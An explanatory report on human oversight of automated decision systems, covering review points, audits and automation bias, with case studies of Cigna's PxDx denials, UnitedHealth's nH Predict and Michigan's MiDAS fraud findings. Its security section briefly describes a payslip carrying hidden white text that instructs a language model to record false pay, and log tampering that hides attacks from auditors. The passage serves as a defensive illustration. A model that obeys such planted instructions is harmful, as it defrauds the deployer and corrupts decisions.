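# Human oversight of AI decision systems: output audits, review points and assigned roles

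## What human oversight of an AI decision system consists of

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, which scan a doctor reads first and which applicant gets an interview. An AI decision system is software that makes, scores or recommends such decisions, whether it learned its method from data (machine learning) or follows simpler rules that a programmer wrote. Human oversight is the work of watching such a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the organisation has to assign this work deliberately, and that the work succeeds if harm becomes rarer or less severe.

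Organisations that use these systems usually promise that staff will check the outputs on a schedule, that a person will review critical decisions, and that named people will be responsible for data, security and compliance. People commonly call this "a human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase reassures people without informing them, because it doesn't specify who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect. They consider loops of any kind a poor metaphor for decision systems. Regulators and vendors still use the metaphor, so it helps to define the terms with a concrete case.

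### One loan application, from payslip to appeal

Suppose Ana applies to her bank for a €12,000 loan and uploads a payslip showing monthly pay of €3,100. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. It bought the software from a provider, the organisation that builds or sells it. A text-recognition module misreads the payslip and records her pay as €1,300. A scoring module combines that figure with her credit history and puts her chance of default at 9%; with the right figure, it would have been 3%. The system automatically approves applications with a chance of default under 4% and sends the rest to a loan officer with a recommendation. Ana's file arrives marked "decline", the officer agrees, and the bank sends a refusal.

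People could have caught this at four points:

- Before the decision, the loan officer could have opened the scanned payslip and compared it with the recorded pay.
- During operation, an analyst who watches the day's figures could have paused the system if refusals had jumped.
- Afterwards, an auditor who re-examines old files could find the error, probably weeks after Ana got her letter.
- On appeal, Ana herself can object, and a second officer can look again.

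The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed much the same places for people to act in a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar. She added that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples, and that it can be a standing requirement or happen only when an affected person asks for it.

The appeal has one advantage over the other three because it begins with Ana, who knows her real salary. But she can use that knowledge only if the bank tells her which pay figure it relied on. If the bank writes only that her score was too low, she has nothing to correct. Many people also never appeal, so a bank that relies on appeals to find its errors will miss most of the errors that affect them.

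### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a gate because no decision comes out without the human contribution. Ana's loan officer is a gate, and so is an officer who clicks "approve" all day without reading anything, since the test is whether the person's action is needed to produce the decision, regardless of its quality.

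An officer in the loop sees one file at a time, perhaps in great detail, but can't see patterns across files. If the software misread forty payslips that week and the bank spread them over fifteen officers, each officer saw only two or three of them. She also works from what the screen shows her, which in Ana's case was the recorded pay, with the scanned payslip a couple of clicks away.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them. The bank's analyst has this role for the loans that the system approves automatically. She sees approval rates, alerts and unusual volumes. One misread payslip among 800 applications a day doesn't noticeably change any of these. If the bank pays out within seconds, she also can't stop the loan that alerted her to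 a problem, only later ones.

The same software can therefore have a human in the loop for some files and on the loop for others. A bank that advertises "a human in the loop" may have one only for applications above its 4% threshold.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), people "over the loop" set the system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. At Ana's bank, this is the credit risk committee, which chose the 4% line and reads a quarterly report on defaults and refusals. Shepherdson, who heads a company that teaches AI governance, also includes in this category the power to restrict, pause or retire a system, and the auditors who check that controls work (*‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, 2026). The committee has the widest view and the most power, but it learns of harm late and never sees Ana.

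These labels are not standard. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) use another term, human-in-command, which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as people holding ultimate authority over the system. Anyone reading a vendor's description should look for what the person does and when.

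To choose a mode, the PDPC suggests starting from how likely and how severe the harm is, then asking whether it is reversible and whether a person could take part at all. (In high-speed financial trading, nobody could approve each trade.) Darapaneni and colleagues would combine the modes by stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. That seems right for lending, though where to draw the line between the two groups then becomes an important decision. Ana's bank drew it using the score that the misread payslip had distorted. The error at least sent her application to an officer, but an error in the other direction, €1,300 read as €3,100, could have led to automatic approval without human review.

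### Review points, output audits and system audits

A review point is a defined step at which a person must examine a case before it goes further. An output audit is a planned check of a set of past outputs against a standard. Baum and Laux distinguish the two by whether someone can still intervene before the output takes effect, however much time has passed. If the bank holds its refusals until Friday and an officer must examine them before the letters go out, that is a review point. It is an audit if the letters go out daily and someone studies them on Friday. The audit can improve the next week's decisions, but it helps Ana only if the bank also reopens the files in which it finds errors.

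An output audit can involve sampling decision logs. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes sampling at a defined rate, such as 10%, from both positive and negative outcomes. A 10% sample has a 10% chance of containing any particular person's file. If the same fault affects $k$ files, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is roughly $1 - 0.9^k$, which is 41% for five files and 88% for twenty. Sampling is therefore a decent way to discover a recurring fault, but it can't be relied on to catch an error in one person's case.

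Including refusals in an audit is especially important in lending. A bank finds out about its bad approvals when borrowers stop paying, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it can't detect mistaken refusals unless someone re-examines them.

The standard an auditor applies matters at least as much as the sample size. Ana's refusal will pass if the auditor accepts the recorded pay of €1,300 and checks only whether the officer followed policy, but it will fail if the auditor goes back to the payslip.

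A system audit, by contrast, checks whether the procedures are in place. The auditor looks for documented roles, training, a working way to override the system (to depart from what it recommended), and an escalation route. The EDPS checklist has many items of this kind, including a maximum workload per shift, authority for operators to halt the whole system without reprisal, and an independent third-party audit that covers the operators' roles as well as the software. Ana's bank could satisfy all of these while its software kept swapping digits. It could also make excellent decisions for a month without having authorised anyone to stop the system if the next month went badly. An organisation that reports passing its audit therefore tells readers little unless it specifies which kind.

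### Monitor, assess, decide, intervene

Review points and audits set when people check the system. Gaube and colleagues describe what overseers then do as a repeating cycle of four steps, in which they monitor the system, assess the risk in what they find, decide on a response, and intervene. The intervention changes how the system is used, which gives them something new to monitor.

In their worked example, an AI tool analyses scans and radiologists review its findings. The cycle runs at two scales, with different people at each.

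| Step | One scan | Many scans |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The radiologist checks the AI's output and spots a false alarm or a missed finding | Clinical safety officers follow trends on a dashboard |
| Assess risk | The radiologist judges that the error endangers the patient | A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern and considers over- and under-treatment |
| Decide | The radiologist decides to override the output | The radiology governance committee limits the AI to certain patient groups |
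| Intervene | The radiologist changes the AI's report | The clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor |

Gaube and colleagues call the first scale real-time oversight and the second systemic oversight. They add a compliance layer, in which, for instance, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order developers to retrain the model. The layers depend on each other. If a radiologist corrects a report without telling anyone, that patient is protected, but the safety officers don't learn of the error. Systemic oversight can also reveal drift, which can't be seen in a single scan. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in its data, equipment or surroundings.

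On their account, monitoring can fail in three ways: the overseer lacks the information, has it but doesn't notice it, or notices it but misreads it. The loan officer had Ana's payslip but didn't notice the mismatch, so a screen that shows the scan beside the recorded figure would probably help the officer more than another training course. Intervention requires a person who is able and authorised to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available.

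The radiologist in the example both uses the tool and oversees it, as does the loan officer. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these roles, because a person who must keep the process moving is badly placed to keep a critical distance from it. Where nobody else can take on the oversight role, they suggest putting a structurally independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level.

The framework came out of the same 2025 seminar and was tested by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, the exercise revealed that two designated overseers could each have assumed that the other was responsible. This is evidence that the template helps people think through a design, but the exercise didn't measure how many errors the resulting oversight would catch.

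### Three responsibilities that need an owner

Assigning each oversight duty to a named person helps prevent two overseers from each leaving a matter to the other. EU law requires organisations that use high-risk systems to do this. Three duties are common.

Data integrity is the assurance that data are complete, accurate, traceable and protected from unauthorised change. Ana's payslip is one example of its failure. Gaube and colleagues give another in their hiring example, where software transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants' answers. Poor audio produces transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. The scoring module may be working as designed, so the owner of data integrity has to watch the transcription step before it. In the example, a warning tool tracks audio quality and transcription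 errors for that purpose.

Security means preventing people from manipulating the system or accessing it without permission. Suppose Ana's bank replaces its text-recognition module with a language model, and a fraudster uploads a payslip with white text on a white background that instructs the model to record pay of €9,000. The system then approves the loan automatically. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this type of failure, in which a poisoned document triggers an action. Gaube and colleagues note that attackers can also target the oversight itself. For example, someone who can edit the decision log can hide an attack from every auditor who relies on it.

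Compliance means keeping the system's use within the law and the organisation's own rules. Darapaneni and colleagues used synthetic data to construct a case in which an AI agent services loans and proposes which accounts to freeze or send to collection. The lender holds no record of sex, but the agent infers it from names. In a log of 6,000 accounts, the agent proposed adverse action for 36.9% of the people it took for women and 31.2% of those it took for men, and at equal risk the gap averaged 6.0 percentage points. The researchers planted the bias, so the figures show that a log audit can detect such a fault but do not measure how common it is. In their scenario, a person reviews about 300 of these proposals a day. That reviewer could consider each one carefully and still miss the gap, because it appears only in the totals.

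According to the PDPC, Mastercard assigns some of these duties to specific officers. Its chief data officer and chief privacy officer review whether the data suit the purpose and whether the company has sufficiently reduced potential harm to individuals. Its chief information security officer ensures that designers build in security from the start. All three sit on a council that examines only the projects the company has scored as high risk, so whoever does the scoring determines which projects the council examines.

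### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining them. Both appear in a log as "officer agreed". An officer with automation bias may well open Ana's payslip, see €3,100, and assume that the system's result reflects something she has overlooked, while an officer who rubber-stamps never opens it. Researchers have measured automation bias among child welfare screeners and physicians. Showing the payslip more prominently might help an officer with this bias, but it won't help one who rubber-stamps if she has only ninety seconds per file.

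Lack of time is the most obvious cause of rubber-stamping. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Targets and managers can have the same effect. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. In Poland, employment advisers were allowed to override a system that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some local managers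 discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but in effect follows the system.

A low override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention, because it can also result from a very accurate system. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, and auditing a sample of the cases where the two agreed. The EDPS checklist adds planting errors where they can't affect real people, and recording how many the operators catch and how quickly.

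## Health insurance claims: physicians who sign denials in batches

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, employs doctors, called medical directors, to do these reviews. In March 2023 the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that these doctors signed batches of denials for some cheap tests and treatments without opening the patients' files. The batches came from software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

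### From mismatched codes to a signed letter

A physician who bills Cigna sends one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx software checks the diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the software queues the claim for denial, a medical director signs the denial electronically along with many others, and the patient gets a letter with that doctor's name on it. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that fifty denials took about ten seconds.

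Like Ana's loan officer, the medical directors were in the loop, because one of them had to click before any denial went out. The loan officer could have opened the payslip, but according to former employees, the medical directors saw no patient records at this step. With only two codes, a doctor can confirm that they don't match but can't judge whether the patient needed the test.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, had a $350 blood test in 2021 for persistent bone pain, and it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter cited his records, so reviewing a patient's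 file doesn't guarantee a sensible decision.

Alan Muney, whose team built the system, gave ProPublica the economic reason for it. Ordinarily a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it cost less to pay for a cheap test than to deny it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and its officials expected more than 17,800 extra denials a year and savings of about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At even $200 per denial, the usual review would have cost about $3.6 million, so the plan would have saved money only if Cigna skipped that review.

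### The reviewer-time calculation

ProPublica's documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each, enough to open the file and read the treating doctor's notes, would have taken about 25,000 hours. The table below assumes that a physician reviewing claims full-time works about 350 hours in two months.

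| Time per denial | Total for 300,000 denials | Full-time physicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 71 |

Five minutes is only an illustration, and some mismatches surely take less time, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor working full time on nothing else would have had about ten seconds for each.

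This calculation needs only the number of cases and the hours that reviewers spent on them, so it works for any organisation that promises human review. It can show that reviewers had too little time to review the cases, though having enough time doesn't prove that they reviewed them well. Cigna already had much of the data, and every month it sent its medical directors a scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

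### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is software that matches codes, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. It also said the process can't deny anyone care, because it begins after treatment, when the physician sends the bill. In a longer fact sheet, Cigna wrote that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna claims. A physician can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and physicians in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for refused claims. In a statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the company called the process an industry-standard review, similar to those of other insurers and of CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

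Parts of this are fair. Refusing to pay for a finished blood test is less dangerous than refusing to allow an operation, and a lookup table is easier to check than a machine-learning model. But whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for oversight, because a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple rule's output as easily as a complex model's. The 94% figure describes the approvals, which nobody disputes. If the other 6% is the 300,000 denials, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months.

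The comparison with CMS is weaker. ProPublica reported that Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims but don't reject claims on medical grounds this way. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In its fact sheet, Cigna also presents physician review as an advantage over CMS, saying that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

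### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that the PxDx system made those decisions instead. Cigna responded that doctors used the system, so doctors made the decisions.

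Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He held that Cigna couldn't reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the facts alleged, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. He therefore let some of the plaintiffs go ahead with claims that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and had violated California's unfair competition law.

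The ruling addressed whether the complaint described a breach of the law. A judge doesn't decide the merits at this stage, as Courthouse News explained in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Drozd took the 1.2-second figure from the complaint, where it came from ProPublica, so the ruling doesn't independently confirm it. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Kisting-Leung and two others couldn't challenge PxDx because a Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that it hadn't processed their claims, and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

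By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, after a third left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that they finish arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. Cigna faces a second class action in Connecticut over PxDx.

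### nH Predict and the length of a nursing home stay

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that may influence a decision much earlier. It comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after patients leave hospital. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the suit, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

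The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. UnitedHealth denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool for planning care and describes a review point before every denial. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, apparently mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who have had eight to twelve weeks of training and examine each patient's clinical information individually.

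On paper, this is a much better design than batch signing. Whether it worked that way depends on facts that aren't yet public, including how many cases each medical director handles, so outsiders can't do the calculation that was so damaging to Cigna. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is right, coordinators had a personal reason to refer patients for possible denial as the predicted date approached, however carefully the medical director then read the file.

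No court has decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves that question for later. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't separate the tool's effect from the effects of naviHealth's staff and policies, and many of the denials could have been correct.

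UnitedHealth argued that the work of its internal AI Review Board was irrelevant to the lawsuit, but the court ordered the company to produce the board's documents on nH Predict and name its members. The court also ordered documents on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. The documents may eventually show whether the people responsible for oversight saw a problem and had the power to act on it. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing in August over a defence UnitedHealth wanted to add.

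### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The complaint in the UnitedHealth case alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter identifies the complaint as the source of the 90% error rate that many posts about the case attribute to nH Predict.

At those rates, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of the appeals. Nobody re-examines the other 99,800 denials. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because patients who appeal aren't a random sample of those denied.

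How far the reversal rate misleads depends on who appeals. Let $e$ be the share of all denials that are wrong, $r$ the share of appeals that succeed, and $k$ the number of times likelier a wrongly denied patient is to appeal than a correctly denied one. If appeals always reach the right answer, then

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = k \cdot \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, the left side is 9. If both groups are equally likely to appeal ($k = 1$), the error rate is 90%. If wrongly denied patients are nine times as likely to appeal, it is 50%, and if they are 81 times as likely, it is 10%. It is plausible that wrongly denied patients appeal more often, since people with a strong case and a supportive doctor have more reason to fight. But the patients who most need nursing care may be too ill to appeal, and then the true rate would be above 90%.

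Appeals don't always reach the right answer, either. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal and won his second over the same blood test. An insurer can also reverse a denial after receiving a document it didn't have before, in which case the original reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on an incomplete file.

The 0.2% figure is doubtful too. It also appears in the complaint against Cigna, where a footnote attributes it to a study of 2021 denials in plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. PBS News Hour reported similar federal data, in which people appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. Those figures don't cover Medicare Advantage, the private form of Medicare that Lokken had, or PxDx, for which Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal.

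For Medicare Advantage as a whole, Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that about 12% of those denials were appealed, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. These figures give a more useful minimum, since they imply that insurers reversed at least 9.6% of all their denials, or about 300,000. Many patients therefore had to appeal to get approvals they were eventually given, and the 88% of denials that nobody appealed remain unexamined. To learn its real error rate, an insurer would have to re-examine a random sample of all its denials, appealed or not.

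### Would California's rules have stopped the batches?

When PxDx produced the 2022 denials, California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that PxDx complied because its medical directors are doctors. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might be in a legal grey zone, but that the legal department said it was OK.

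SB 1120, in force since January 2025, makes that defence much harder. It covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so Cigna's point about the label wouldn't help. The tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision, considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

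If the former employees described PxDx accurately, it would fail the California test, because its doctors weren't shown the clinical history they would have to consider. The main improvement over the older rule is that reviewers must look at particular information, which resembles the European question of whether a person's involvement was meaningful. But SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum review time, limit the number of cases per doctor or require a record of whether the reviewer opened the file. An insurer could put a short summary of each patient's history beside fifty claims, keep the single "sign" button, and argue that its doctors had considered everything.

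Because both laws concern medical necessity, an insurer could also try to reclassify the denials, rejecting a mismatched claim as a billing error and inviting the treating physician to correct the code. That would be sensible if the code had been mistyped. But van Terheyden's doctor had ordered a useful test for a reason that wasn't on Cigna's list. Calling that a billing error would turn a medical disagreement into an administrative one, and the insurer's physician would never review it.

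Many patients fall outside these state laws. Drozd held that the older California rule could apply to the plans in the Cigna case because it regulates insurance, but federal law generally exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance rules. Federal law also overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage, which is why several of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth failed.

SB 1120 would probably have made PxDx unlawful for the plans it covers, but it's less clear that the law would have prevented the practice. The older rule was already in force during the 2022 denials, and it took leaked documents to expose them. A regulator that regularly collected case counts and review times could have found the practice years earlier by dividing review time by the number of cases. A log of whether each reviewer opened the file would also make it harder to defend a process in which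 reviewers see only a summary and click one button.

### The humanwashing objection

Wilson, Swana and colleagues' complaint about humanwashing applies especially to signed denial letters. A patient who reads that a named doctor found a test unnecessary will reasonably assume that the doctor considered the case, and some patients will conclude that an appeal is pointless. On this view, a nominal reviewer can be worse than none, because the signature gives the decision medical authority without any medical judgement and lets the insurer tell regulators that a physician was involved.

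Keeping a doctor's name on a denial has some value because it identifies someone who is answerable for the decision. Cigna says its medical directors are available to discuss a refusal with the treating physician. The promise of a human reviewer has also helped the plaintiffs in both lawsuits, where important surviving claims depend on documents saying that medical staff would decide. Those claims would have been much harder to bring if the insurers had openly promised only a software check.

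Still, that protection comes years later and only for people who find a lawyer. For a $200 test, an explanatory letter would serve most patients better than a doctor's signature. It would state that software had found a mismatch between two codes, that no doctor had read the file, and which codes would have matched. With that letter, Van Terheyden's doctor could have seen at once what to dispute. Under California's rules, an insurer can't send such a letter as a final refusal on medical grounds, but it could send it as a query and leave any refusal to a doctor who has read the answer.

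## Unemployment benefits: a fraud system without review, and weekly audits of claims

At Cigna, a doctor had to click before a denial went out, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made many of its findings of benefit fraud without even that step. From October 2013 to August 2015, its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), could find people guilty of fraud, fine them and start collecting the money before any employee had looked at the case. Over the same period, a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) required every state to re-investigate a random sample of its claims each week. These audits were thorough, but they probably missed most of the fraud findings.

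### From a wage mismatch to a garnished paycheck

MiDAS followed logic trees, chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned into software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in a 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five people whom the agency had found guilty of fraud:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers had reported with the benefits that people had claimed, and flagged discrepancies.
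2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, by post or through an online account.
3. If no answer came within 14 days by post or 10 days online, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even from a claimant who also said the error was unintentional.
4. It issued notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
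5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. If these didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages.

Fraud means misleading the agency on purpose, but MiDAS had no way to assess intent and treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as proof of fraud. Many people didn't reply because they never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits, some through dormant online accounts, according to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The form also didn't warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

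Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had quit voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, but she had stopped reading the agency's messages because she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. An agency witness believed that staff had made the finding in her case. Even if they had, staff used the same logic trees as the software, which required a finding of fraud when nobody answered.

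The wage comparison was also flawed because employers report wages by the quarter, while people claim benefits by the week. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other six. If the wages are spread evenly over all thirteen weeks, they come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $500 in each of the six weeks without work. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had recommended spreading earnings this way when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

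Missing data made things worse, because MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* recounts that records the Detroit Free Press obtained point to a major failure in importing data into the system.

### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a state review of some of them had found the system wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The 93% figure therefore covers fewer than half of the flagged cases, and it is a reliable guide to the rest only if the first cases reviewed were picked at random.

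In August 2017, the agency finished re-examining every unappealed fraud finding from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
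| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. In all, the agency had alleged fraud against 49,910 people, some more than once, and was refunding more than $20.8 million. For the fully automated findings, 85% is a better figure than 93% because it covers all the unappealed cases.

Some people whose fraud findings were reversed still owed money. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Bridge Michigan goes further than the agency, writing that the system flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims. Even so, being found to have committed fraud rather than made a mistake was expensive. Without the fraud finding, Cahoo would have owed at most $7,095.

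Findings that involved an investigator were reversed less often, which is some evidence that human review helped, though the software may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators. A 44% reversal rate is still terrible. In an interim count of 6,872 reversals of these findings, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72% to averaged quarterly wages. An investigator who accepts the averaged figure will repeat the software's mistake, much as Ana's loan officer did with the misread payslip.

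Michigan's data also allow a rare comparison between appealed and unappealed cases. The state auditor found that judges upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If that rate holds for all 4,955 appealed cases, about 72% of all fraud findings were wrong, compared with 92% of those appealed. By the formula used for the UnitedHealth denials, wrongly accused people were about four and a half times as likely to appeal as correctly accused people, but only about 9% of the wrongly accused appealed.

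### Who could have stopped it

CSG had advised the agency against full automation. Under its proposal, MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. Examiners would have had to send the case to a manager for approval only if they disagreed with the recommendation. This would have made agreeing easier, so the review might have caught fewer errors than its designers hoped. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the finding too punitive.

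Within the agency, the knowledge and the power to act were in different places. In a later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the court described several of the people involved:

- Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, said he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". It isn't clear which director he told.
- Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, could approve changes and received updates at least every two weeks. Her name appeared on the fraud forms under "authorized by". She testified that she was unaware of any issues with the system.
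- Debra Singleton, who ran the collection unit, had no power to stop collections. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and ring customer service.

Moffet-Massey had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September a federal official wrote to her that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation and "may not be made by an automated system". The agency disagreed with this reading of the rules, but in November the U.S. Department of Labor formally found a violation.

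In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, agreeing to suspend collection on the automated findings and to review them. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement also committed it to keeping the practices it had adopted since the switch-off. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

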